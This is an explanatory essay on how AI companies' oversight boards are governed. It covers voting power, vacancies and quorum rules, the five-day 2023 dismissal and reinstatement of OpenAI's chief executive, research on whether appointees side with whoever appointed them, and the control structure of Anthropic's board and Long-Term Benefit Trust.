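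The panel's moderator, Eric Segall, asked whether one person should have so much power. Volokh replied that when people's views line up on a scale, somebody is bound to be in the middle. He is right, but Epstein and Jacobi's findings suggest that others can be near the middle too. A board with several members there keeps much of the moderating effect and depends less on any one of them.

### Ties and smaller majorities

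An empty seat can affect a board's votes as much as a new appointment can. On the earlier board with two blocs of four and a single centrist, every vote is a tie if the centrist leaves and nobody fills the seat. If a member of one bloc leaves instead, that bloc has three votes. It used to win half the time, but now the most it can get is a four-to-four tie when the centrist joins it. The other bloc still wins whenever the centrist joins it.

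The Supreme Court had only eight justices for more than a year after Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, because the Senate refused to consider President Obama's nominee. When the justices tie, the lower court's ruling stands but sets no national precedent. In June 2016 a four-to-four vote left in place an order that blocked Obama's plan to shield some four million immigrants from deportation. Senators had affected the outcome by keeping the seat empty.

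Vacancies, whether from neglect or strategy, can leave a few members to act for a whole board, and those members may not be representative of it. In 2011 the US Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises on government secrecy, was down to four of its nine members. The terms of the five White House appointees had expired, leaving only congressional appointees, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *White House Nominations to Oversight Panels Lag*. One official blamed the vacancies on the difficulty of finding qualified people who could get security clearance, and thought the board was still balanced and effective.

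### Boards without a quorum

The clearest case of keeping seats empty as a strategy is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes between governments. It has seven seats, and three members must hear each appeal. Any one of the WTO's more than 160 member governments can keep a seat empty by objecting to an appointment. The United States blocked a sitting member's reappointment in 2016 and every appointment from 2017 on, complaining that the body exceeded its authority and missed its deadlines.

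The terms of two of the last three members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body ended in December 2019, and it has had no quorum since. The last member left in November 2020. By early 2025 the United States had rejected proposals to start filling the seats more than 80 times, under presidents of both parties.

A government that loses a World Trade Organization case can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members, because a first-stage ruling has no force while an appeal is pending. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against its ban on nickel ore exports. The European Union, China and other members have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not joined.

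The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's privacy, lost its quorum in a different way. It needs three of its five members to act. Slow nominations had already hampered it in 2011, when the Federation of American Scientists reported that President Obama had named nominees for only two seats.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members. Another seat was vacant, so one Republican remained and the board could no longer issue reports in its own name. Two of the dismissed members sued and won before a federal judge that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision on the FTC's commissioners weakened their case further, because Congress had not explicitly protected this board's members from dismissal.

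Both bodies had a fixed quorum, so whoever controlled their seats could stop their work without changing their powers. The FTC avoids that because its quorum shrinks with its membership, but this allows decisions by very few members, such as the 2-0 vote on Rytr. Neither rule is safe if one authority can both remove members and decline to replace them.

The quorum matters especially for a safety committee that must vote to delay a model's launch. Suppose such a committee has five members and a quorum of four. Two resignations would leave it unable to vote, and the launch would go ahead. Members who resign in protest, as most of Axon's ethics board did, could therefore allow the plan they oppose to proceed.

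## How did OpenAI's board come to dismiss its chief executive with four votes?

On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive by the votes of four of its six directors. Five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, the board took Altman back, and three of the four gave up their seats. Empty seats on the board had made the dismissal possible by lowering the number of votes it needed, whereas empty seats on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had left that body unable to function.

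The directors explained little at the time. Most of the detail comes from testimony in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought against the company and Altman. The case went to trial in spring 2026.

### From nine directors to six

OpenAI's charter required the directors to represent humanity's interests rather than investors'. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article published just after the dismissal, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members. The board also decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point.

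The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left that year and nobody replaced them. Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, announced in March that he was leaving, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left to run for president. Shivon Zilis, an executive in Musk's companies who had joined the board in 2020, also left, as Local News Matters (2026) reported from the trial.

That left three founders and three outsiders. The founders were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders, called the independent directors in the testimony, were Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

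In sworn testimony on October 1, 2025, reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal "didn't seem feasible". He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one through what he described as a series of rapid departures, though he could not remember who had left.

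The departures also changed how many votes were needed to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal took a simple majority of the nonprofit's board, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The table shows how the vote would have gone at each board size, assuming that everyone other than Sutskever and the three independent directors would have backed Altman.

| Directors | Votes for a majority | Were Sutskever and the three independents enough? | Were the three independents enough alone? |
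|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Five | No | No |
| Eight | Five | No | No |
| Seven | Four | Yes | No |
| Six | Four | Yes | No |
| Four, once Altman and Brockman were off the board | Three | Yes | Yes |

The second of the three departures therefore made four votes enough. The assumption about loyalties may be too strong, though. Zilis testified that several incidents had made her doubt Altman's candour, so on the larger board she might have cast a fifth vote to dismiss him.

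### Sutskever's vote

By the Banzhaf measure the six directors had equal power, at 0.3125 each, but two of them were certain to oppose the dismissal. All four of the others had to agree. If any one had refused, the motion would have failed and Altman would have stayed. (If the rule had counted only the directors at a meeting, as Meta's Oversight Board does, three of the four would have been enough.)

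Each of the four was pivotal, but only Sutskever's vote was in doubt. He was a founder and an employee, and had once sided with Altman against Toner. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products. Altman was unhappy about it because the FTC was investigating the company. Sutskever, who remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He testified that at one point he had supported removing her or asking her to leave.

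Willison (2023) quotes an argument by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Toner's removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and make the majority permanent. Gwern argued that the two sides had been unable to agree on new directors because both understood this.

On a board of six, Sutskever's support gave Altman only a three-three tie. On a board of five without Toner, it would have given him three votes, enough to appoint new directors. After two friendly appointments, Altman's side would have had four of seven votes even without Sutskever. But expelling Toner also required a majority, so the three founders would have needed a fourth vote or her agreement to leave. Altman's intentions are also less certain than the arithmetic.

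Sutskever thus had a choice that few swing members get. He could join the independent directors and remove Altman, or help Altman gain a majority that might soon not have needed Sutskever's vote.

### What the four directors relied on

Toner traced the decision to Sutskever confiding his concerns to her. One or more of the independent directors then asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever recalled that it was most likely D'Angelo. He responded with a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another.

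Sutskever sent his memo about Altman to the three independent directors through an email service that deletes messages, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he said "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. So Altman and Brockman, two of the six directors, knew nothing of the case against them, and the full board never discussed it.

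Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and checked little of it. The memo repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job. She had heard it from another executive, and Sutskever did not ask that executive about it. He named people the directors might want to interview, but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. When asked why he had not spoken to several of them himself, he said it had not occurred to him. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

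OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner testified that Altman had told the directors that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need this review. Sutskever's memo covered a related dispute among the executives, but he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had been reviewed or what position Altman had taken on the review.

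The independent directors had experience of their own to go on. They did not know in advance about the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and Toner later said in an interview that they had learned of it on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. In her deposition, McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and real doubt that the directors could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner spoke of a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

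Altman disputes this. He told the court there had been misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Murati's position is harder to determine than any other witness's. She supplied most of the directors' evidence but did not stand by the conclusion they drew from it. She testified that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and was at times deceptive with her. But she also said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever, however, testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

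### Five days in November

The four directors voted on November 16 to dismiss Altman and told him by video call the next day. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. Although Brockman was the board's chair, he had not known about the meeting, and he resigned from the company when he heard.

In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". The directors were reluctant to tell the staff more. At one meeting, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within half an hour, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Microsoft, which supplied the company's computing power and much of its money, offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also reported that nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless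 the board reinstated Altman.

The letter's many signatures were weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman than they appear. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, where she expected safety to count for less, according to a court report on the website Sarkari Forms. Many employees also held valuable shares, as Time pointed out in 2024, and the dismissal put the company's valuation of more than $80 billion at risk.

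The four directors had agreed to dismiss Altman, but they disagreed about what should follow. That weekend they discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and recalled that the other three were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. When the executives warned at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied to the effect that this could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever thought that could be true in extreme circumstances, but not in these.

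Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. He then signed the letter calling for Altman's return and voted to reinstate him. He told the court he had feared the instability would destroy the company, and called the reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). He has also said he was not worried about his own shares, but they were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, which is a reason for some caution about his account of his motives.

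Sutskever's change of mind could not restore Altman by itself. With Altman and Brockman off the board, a majority was three votes out of four, and the three independent directors could form one without Sutskever. At least two of them also had to agree to Altman's return.

The directors agreed to Altman's return because the alternative had become so bad. On November 16 the alternative was OpenAI under somebody else, but by the following Tuesday it was a company with hardly any staff. Romer and Rosenthal's budget officials gained from a bad fallback in the same way. The staff and Microsoft had no votes on the board, but together they controlled what would happen if the directors refused.

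Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Sutskever left the company in May 2024. Only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not, at first, to the board, and Altman had to accept an investigation into his conduct. The vote therefore had some lasting effect, though not the one the four directors wanted. Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than the old ones.

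### Overpowered or hasty?

One reading is that the board did its job and lost to people with more leverage. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as a paid expert, told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. He said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one, the board could not accept that even if the model proved safe. His opinion assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts.

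On this reading, the trouble was OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft. Zilis recalled Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, saying during the crisis that his company was "below them, above them, around them". She took this to mean complete control, Field (2026) reported. Altman has partly agreed, saying on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own kind. The remark came up at the trial, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*.

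The other reading is that a small and inexperienced board acted too fast. Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed" because the directors were inexperienced in board matters. *Why Sam Altman was fired* reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues during the crisis that the dispute had grown out of competition for computing power inside OpenAI and that the board was badly equipped to handle it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI by then, so Scott was not a neutral observer.

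After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, when it also returned Altman to the board. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Sutskever saw no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too far removed to judge the investigation.

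The two readings are less opposed than they look. The directors had the right to act and serious grounds for distrust, but their file was full of second-hand claims, which may be one reason they explained so little to staff who demanded reasons. A stronger case, made openly, might have kept some employees on their side. It would not have changed who owned the computers or who could offer the whole staff new jobs, and the board's lack of control over both seems the more important weakness. The dismissal lasted five days before the pressure reversed it.

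The trial did not settle which reading is right. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission and sought their removal. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that in May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims.

OpenAI made it harder to dismiss its chief executive in October 2025, when it began requiring the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors. With seven such directors, dismissal takes five votes, so any three can block it. Under the old rule, four votes would have been enough. Shopifreaks reports Schizer's view that Altman needs only two directors besides himself to block a dismissal, but that would be right only if his own vote counted, and the rule excludes employees.

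## Do members rule in favour of whoever appointed them?

According to one account of OpenAI's 2023 dispute, the directors could not agree on new board members because each side expected appointees to vote with whoever had chosen them. Courts and arbitration tribunals publish enough decisions to test that expectation. Their members often side with their appointers, but the tendency is strong in some types of case and absent in others, and it can have several causes.

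### Three reasons for a match

If a company appoints someone to its safety board and that member supports the company in eight votes out of ten, the voting record fits three explanations. The company may have picked a person who already shared its views (selection), the member may feel loyal to whoever appointed them (loyalty), or the member may hope for another term (reappointment).

Other evidence can distinguish between selection, loyalty and the hope of reappointment. If selection is the cause, a member's earlier writings should predict their votes, and they would have voted the same way for a different appointer. If loyalty is the cause, groups of members with the same average views would vote differently depending on who chose them, but detecting this would require assigning appointers at random. If members hope for another term, their votes should change once no further term is possible,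 for instance just before compulsory retirement.

The cause also determines how long the appointing authority's influence lasts. An authority that only selects members has no power over them after appointment, and their views may drift, as the US Supreme Court's median did between 1994 and 2003. An authority that also decides on reappointment keeps that power until a member's last term.

### Arbitrators chosen by one side

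Investment arbitration, in which foreign investors bring claims against governments, is a natural place to look for these effects. The investor usually names one arbitrator, the government names another, and a third presides. If the first two always side with whoever named them, the president decides every case.

In 2011 the Dutch arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg published a survey of about 150 awards and decisions. In 34 of them, or 22%, an arbitrator named by one side had written a separate opinion, and in every case that side had lost. Van den Berg (2015), in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, defended the survey against critics and asked why no arbitrator named by a winning side had ever dissented. If dissents were equally likely to come from either side's arbitrator, the chance that all 34 would come from the losing side's arbitrator would be about one in 17 billion.

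That rules out coincidence, but it does not require much partisanship. The winner's arbitrator can dissent only if the loser's arbitrator voted for the winner, so both must have voted against the side that appointed them. Suppose each votes for their own side 80% of the time, independently. In 64 cases out of 100, both do so and the loser's arbitrator dissents. In four, both vote against their own side and the winner's arbitrator dissents. About 94% of dissents would then come from the loser's arbitrator. Real tribunals agree much more often than this model predicts, since 78% of van den Berg's awards had no separate opinion.

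Charles Brower, an arbitrator known for his dissents, and Charles Rosenberg had defended such opinions with the selection explanation, arguing that they reflect an outlook arbitrators share with the parties who name them. Van den Berg doubted that a shared outlook could account for all 34 cases. The arithmetic suggests it could account for nearly all of them, although loyalty and the hope of reappointment would produce the same pattern.

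Some of the opinions were also less partisan than the total makes them look. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator*, objects that van den Berg counted every separate opinion as a dissent. In one case against Egypt, the arbitrator Egypt had named disagreed with the award only on how often interest should be compounded. In a similar count by the law professor Sergio Puig, 35 of 54 separate opinions favoured the party that had named the arbitrator, 19 were unclear and none went against that party.

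Rogers also notes that a large majority of awards are unanimous, and takes this as a sign that partisanship is limited. That is fair up to a point, but an arbitrator who expects to be outvoted may agree to join a unanimous award in return for lower damages.

### Hiding who made the appointment

In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), Puig and Strezhnev ran an experiment because past cases could not settle the question. They explain that parties do not choose arbitrators at random, so an arbitrator's bias is hard to separate from the reason the party chose that person.

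Puig described an experiment on this question in Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*. Arbitration professionals read a short description of an imaginary dispute. At random, some were told that one of the parties had appointed them, while others did not know who had. All then said how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration. Among 266 participants, those who believed that a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay.

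Selection cannot explain this gap, because random assignment gave both groups the same mix of views on average. Participants also could not win reappointment, because the parties were imaginary, although people who earn their living from such appointments may bring their habits into an experiment. The result is the best evidence in this field that simply knowing who made the appointment changes a decision.

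It is less certain that the effect would be as large in a real case. Rogers quotes the researcher Susan Franck on the difference between answering a survey for 30 to 40 minutes and living with a case for two or three years. Arbitrators also have wide discretion over costs, so the facts may constrain them less there than on the main question. The experiment measured individual arbitrators rather than tribunals, where the other side's arbitrator may cancel out the bias.

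Other sympathies also influence arbitrators. *The David Effect* (2017), a companion experiment with 257 arbitrators, found that they were more likely to reimburse a winning country for its legal costs if it was poor than if it was rich.

Even if members did not know who appointed them, a party could still choose someone with favourable views. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) studies this in disputes between American investors and their brokers. Both sides receive the same randomly generated list of possible arbitrators and influence who is picked from it. Brokerage firms know more than their customers about the arbitrators' records, and the selection tilts towards arbitrators who favour the industry. An equal right to choose therefore gives an advantage to the side that knows the candidates better.

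### What a dissent does for the next appointment

Arbitrators have no fixed terms and need a new appointment for every case. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, followed 472 people who served as arbitrators between 1993 and 2022, through 4,472 appointments as arbitrators, lawyers or expert witnesses. They compared each person's roles before and after their first dissent.

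After an arbitrator's first dissent, their appointments were 28 percentage points more likely to come from a government, 11 points more likely to come from an investor, and 17 points less likely to be as a tribunal's president. A dissent in favour of the investor was associated with a 19-point rise in appointments by investors, and one in favour of the government with a 27-point rise in appointments by governments.

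Peinhardt and Miller argue that dissents advertise an arbitrator's sympathies to future clients, but note that their results are correlations. Their model estimates which of six roles each appointment involved, not how many appointments an arbitrator received, so government appointments could make up a larger share of a dissenter's total without increasing in number. An earlier study by Strezhnev found no link between dissenting and later appointments by a party.

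Both studies found that dissenters became president less often. The president usually holds the deciding vote, and the two arbitrators named by the opposing sides commonly choose the president. Looking partisan may therefore help an arbitrator get named by one side but reduce their chance of becoming president, the most powerful position.

Judges who need someone's approval to keep their jobs provide a cleaner test, because some of them eventually stop needing it. American states differ in how judges keep their seats, and Joanna Shepherd's *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (2009) used that variation to study state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998. It found that judges who depended on a governor or legislature for another term were more likely to vote for the government side in a dispute than judges who did not. Selection alone would not produce this difference, although states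 that reappoint judges may differ in other ways from states that do not.

At the European Court of Human Rights, each member state nominates candidates for one seat, and that state's judge takes part in cases against it. In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), Erik Voeten examined the judges' dissents from a period when their terms were renewable. He found some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments. But judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely than others to find violations by their own governments. Voeten also found no sign that judges favoured their countries' allies. He concluded that the judges mostly voted according to their own views of how far states should be free to interpret human rights. A government therefore still has reason to care about those views when it nominates candidates.

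The hope of another term may also keep members silent. Peinhardt and Miller cite research showing that elected judges in American states withheld dissents in death penalty cases to avoid a voter backlash. An appointing authority may therefore influence a member in ways that are not visible in the public record.

### US appeals courts and the judges sitting alongside

Federal appeals judges in the United States hold office for life, so they need no reappointment, though some hope for promotion to the Supreme Court. They normally hear cases in randomly drawn panels of three. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) used this random assignment as a natural experiment in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*. They tested whether the party of the president who appointed a judge predicted the judge's votes, and whether a judge voted differently depending on the other two members of the panel.

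When researchers presented this kind of data at Brookings (2012), a speaker explained that a liberal vote counted as one and a conservative vote as zero. The liberal vote upheld abortion rights in abortion cases and favoured the defendant in death penalty cases. The speaker stressed that the scores covered only the appointing president's politics and implied nothing about an individual judge's.

The results varied widely by subject. The percentages in the table are approximate.

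| Type of case | Liberal votes by Democratic appointees | Liberal votes by Republican appointees | Did the other panel members matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action | 75% | 50% | Yes |
| Sex discrimination | 50% | 35% | Yes |
| Abortion | 70% | 50% | No |
| Death penalty | 40% | 20% | No |
| Criminal appeals, federalism, takings of private property | Little or no difference | Little or no difference | No |

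Federalism cases concern the limits of the national government's power over the states. Takings cases ask whether the government must pay for property it has taken or restricted. Sunstein and his colleagues later suggested two reasons why appointments made no difference in areas like these. The law may leave judges little choice, or judges of both parties may agree.

Majority voting magnifies the gap between individual judges even when they vote independently. Suppose judges appointed by one party support a claim half the time and judges appointed by the other support it three-quarters of the time. A three-judge panel drawn entirely from the first group would accept 50% of claims, and one drawn entirely from the second would accept 84%. The gap between panels is 34 points, compared with 25 between individuals.

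In affirmative action, sex discrimination and several other areas, the other judges on the panel also affected how a judge voted. Appointees of both parties voted more liberally when sitting with two Democratic appointees and more conservatively when sitting with two Republican ones. In such areas, an authority that fills two of the three seats gains two votes and some influence over the third. But Sunstein and colleagues concluded that in abortion and death penalty cases, judges voted their convictions regardless of who sat with them.

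Richard Revesz had found a similar pattern in *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit* (1997). He examined rulings on the Environmental Protection Agency from the 1970s to the 1990s by this court in Washington, which hears many challenges to federal agencies. The party of the presidents who appointed the two other judges on a panel predicted a judge's vote better than the party of the president who appointed that judge. Judges' votes also followed ideology more closely in disputes about the agency's procedures, which the Supreme Court was less likely to review, than in disputes about the meaning of the law.

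A lone judge might go along with the others because they are persuasive, or because a dissent doesn't seem worth the effort and bad feeling. Peinhardt and Miller cite research finding fewer dissents on appeals courts with fewer judges, where members have to work together more often. A lone judge also has some leverage, because the majority may moderate its ruling to avoid a dissent that would attract a higher court's attention.

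Loyalty to the appointing president is a weak explanation for the party gap in appeals courts, because judges cast many of these votes long after that president had left office. A more plausible explanation is that presidents look for judges who share their views. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* tentatively reports that ideology has significantly less influence in the appeals courts than in the Supreme Court.

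### The ruling on Anthropic

In September 2026 the same Washington court decided a case about Anthropic, an AI developer that had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded Claude from defence systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

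On September 25, a federal court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao formed the majority. President Trump, whose administration was defending the designation, had appointed both. President George H. W. Bush had appointed the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

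The legal dispute was about a statute that defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority applied this word to Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks, and held that the company's motives did not matter. In August, a federal judge in California had struck down a parallel designation under a different statute, which requires that an adversary be responsible for the risk.

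Katsas and Rao were each pivotal, but if the full court reheard the case, the deciding vote would belong to another judge. In January 2024 the court had eleven active judges, of whom Presidents Obama and Biden had appointed seven, Trump three and Bush one. If its membership is still the same and the three panel judges keep their positions, the government would need four of the other eight votes and Anthropic five. Only one of those eight is a Republican appointee, so the government would need the votes of at least three Democratic appointees.

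Which judges are drawn for a panel can therefore matter a great deal. Republican appointees would hold a majority on 46 (28%) of the 165 possible three-judge panels drawn from those eleven judges, although they would be a minority on the full court. In 2025 the full court reversed an earlier ruling and restored two federal board members whom Trump had dismissed. Fox News reported the vote as seven to four, which matches the split by appointing party.

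Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on October 13, 2026 (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, 2026). On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

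One case cannot show that Trump's appointees voted for his Pentagon out of loyalty. When a panel of three splits two to one, any of three pairs can form the majority, so the two Trump appointees would have been the majority one time in three even if appointments had no effect. Party does not explain the split either, because Republican presidents had appointed all three judges.

Katsas and Rao may also have held broad views of executive power long before Trump chose them, which would be a selection effect. At the hearing in May, both questioned whether the court could second-guess the defence secretary about supply risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Testing whether the appointing president mattered would take many comparable cases, with randomly drawn panels and administrations of both parties defending the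 government's side.

### Carrying the findings over to AI boards

Selection probably carries over best to AI boards. The people who fill the seats usually know the candidates or can study their record, as brokerage firms can with arbitrators. The questions that reach these boards, such as whether to release a model with uncertain risks, also tend to have no settled answer, which makes them more like the contested subjects in the appeals courts than like ordinary criminal appeals. A board that applies a precise test agreed in advance might show much smaller differences between members chosen by different people.

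There is less evidence on loyalty. Members of AI boards know who appointed them, and many deal with that person or company for years, whereas participants in Puig and Strezhnev's experiment read a short description. That could make board members more loyal, but long experience of a company could also make them more critical of it, as it did with OpenAI's independent directors. Appointers can also apply pressure directly. Rogers recounts that an arbitrator appointed by the United States in a dispute with a Canadian company later said government officials had warned him that the country could lose its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico if it lost the case. Managers could as easily tell a member of a safety committee that a delay would let a rival take the market.

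The prospect of reappointment affects members differently depending on who decides it. Under the 2023 design of Anthropic's trust, a trustee who wants another term must please the other trustees rather than the company's managers. The findings on arbitrators and state judges are more relevant when the authority that appoints a member also decides on renewal.

Secret votes do not necessarily protect members from pressure by whoever appoints them. An appointing authority cannot reward or punish a vote it never learns about, and according to Peinhardt and Miller, scholars have linked the European Court of Justice's practice of publishing no dissents to its judges' concern about reappointment. But the company directors who appoint a committee's members may hear about its discussions from its staff or sit on the committee themselves. The votes are then secret only from the public, which makes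 the directors' influence harder to detect but no weaker.

Publication alone would not make the effect easy to measure. The appeals court research works because presidents of two parties appoint the judges and the courts assign them to panels at random. One body chooses all the members of OpenAI's safety committee, so there is no second group to compare them with. Even if two authorities each appointed some of the members, a researcher would need nearly 100 votes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 40% support for the company. A five-member committee with two members from the smaller group would have to vote on about 50 disputed questions to produce that many, and probably more, because members tend to vote alike.

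## Who has the deciding say over Anthropic's board?

Two bodies choose Anthropic's directors, whereas one body fills every seat on OpenAI's safety committee. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the group of outside trustees that Anthropic set up in 2023, elects a majority of the board. A company whose members are seven of Anthropic's founders has enough votes to choose the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders control neither the trust nor the founders' company.

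The founders' role is recent. Anthropic wrote seven drafts of the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering, and the first gave the founders no special share and left control with the trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). By October 26, when Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders had added one share carrying 50.1% of the vote on most questions that go to shareholders.

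The result is a company with five classes of stock, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | The founders' company, Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the other directors |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with the remaining 49.9% |
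| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Strategic partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Only Class A and Class N shares have financial value. Class T and Class F shares carry only votes, so their holders can keep control however much or little of the company they own. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that issuing more Class A stock doesn't reduce the founders' percentage either. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity and can give it away without reducing the 50.1%.

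### From the trustees to the chief executive

Anthropic intends the trust to have five independent trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Its trustees must pursue an aim, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people.

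Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees but has had no formal say in choosing trustees since, because the trustees elect their own successors. It is harder to establish how many trustees must agree. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported on October 7 that the agreement governing the trust was still unpublished.

If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of the five can choose most of Anthropic's board. Because trustees serve one-year terms, those three could also replace the other two within a year with people who agree with them.

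Vacant trustee seats would also affect who controls appointments, depending on whether the rule requires a majority of the trustees in office or of all five seats. If two seats were vacant, the first rule would let two trustees choose the directors. Under the second, all three remaining trustees would have to agree, so any one of them could block an appointment, and seats on the company's board would be more likely to stay empty.

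The board has seven seats, and the trust elects four of them. If those four directors agree, they can outvote the other three on any board decision, including who runs the company. The trustees can't make these decisions themselves. Popular AI reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, and they do not approve individual decisions about how Claude behaves.

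That is why the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*) that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it had chosen most of the board. This is correct, but the trustees could elect four directors who wanted a new chief executive, and those directors could then vote for one.

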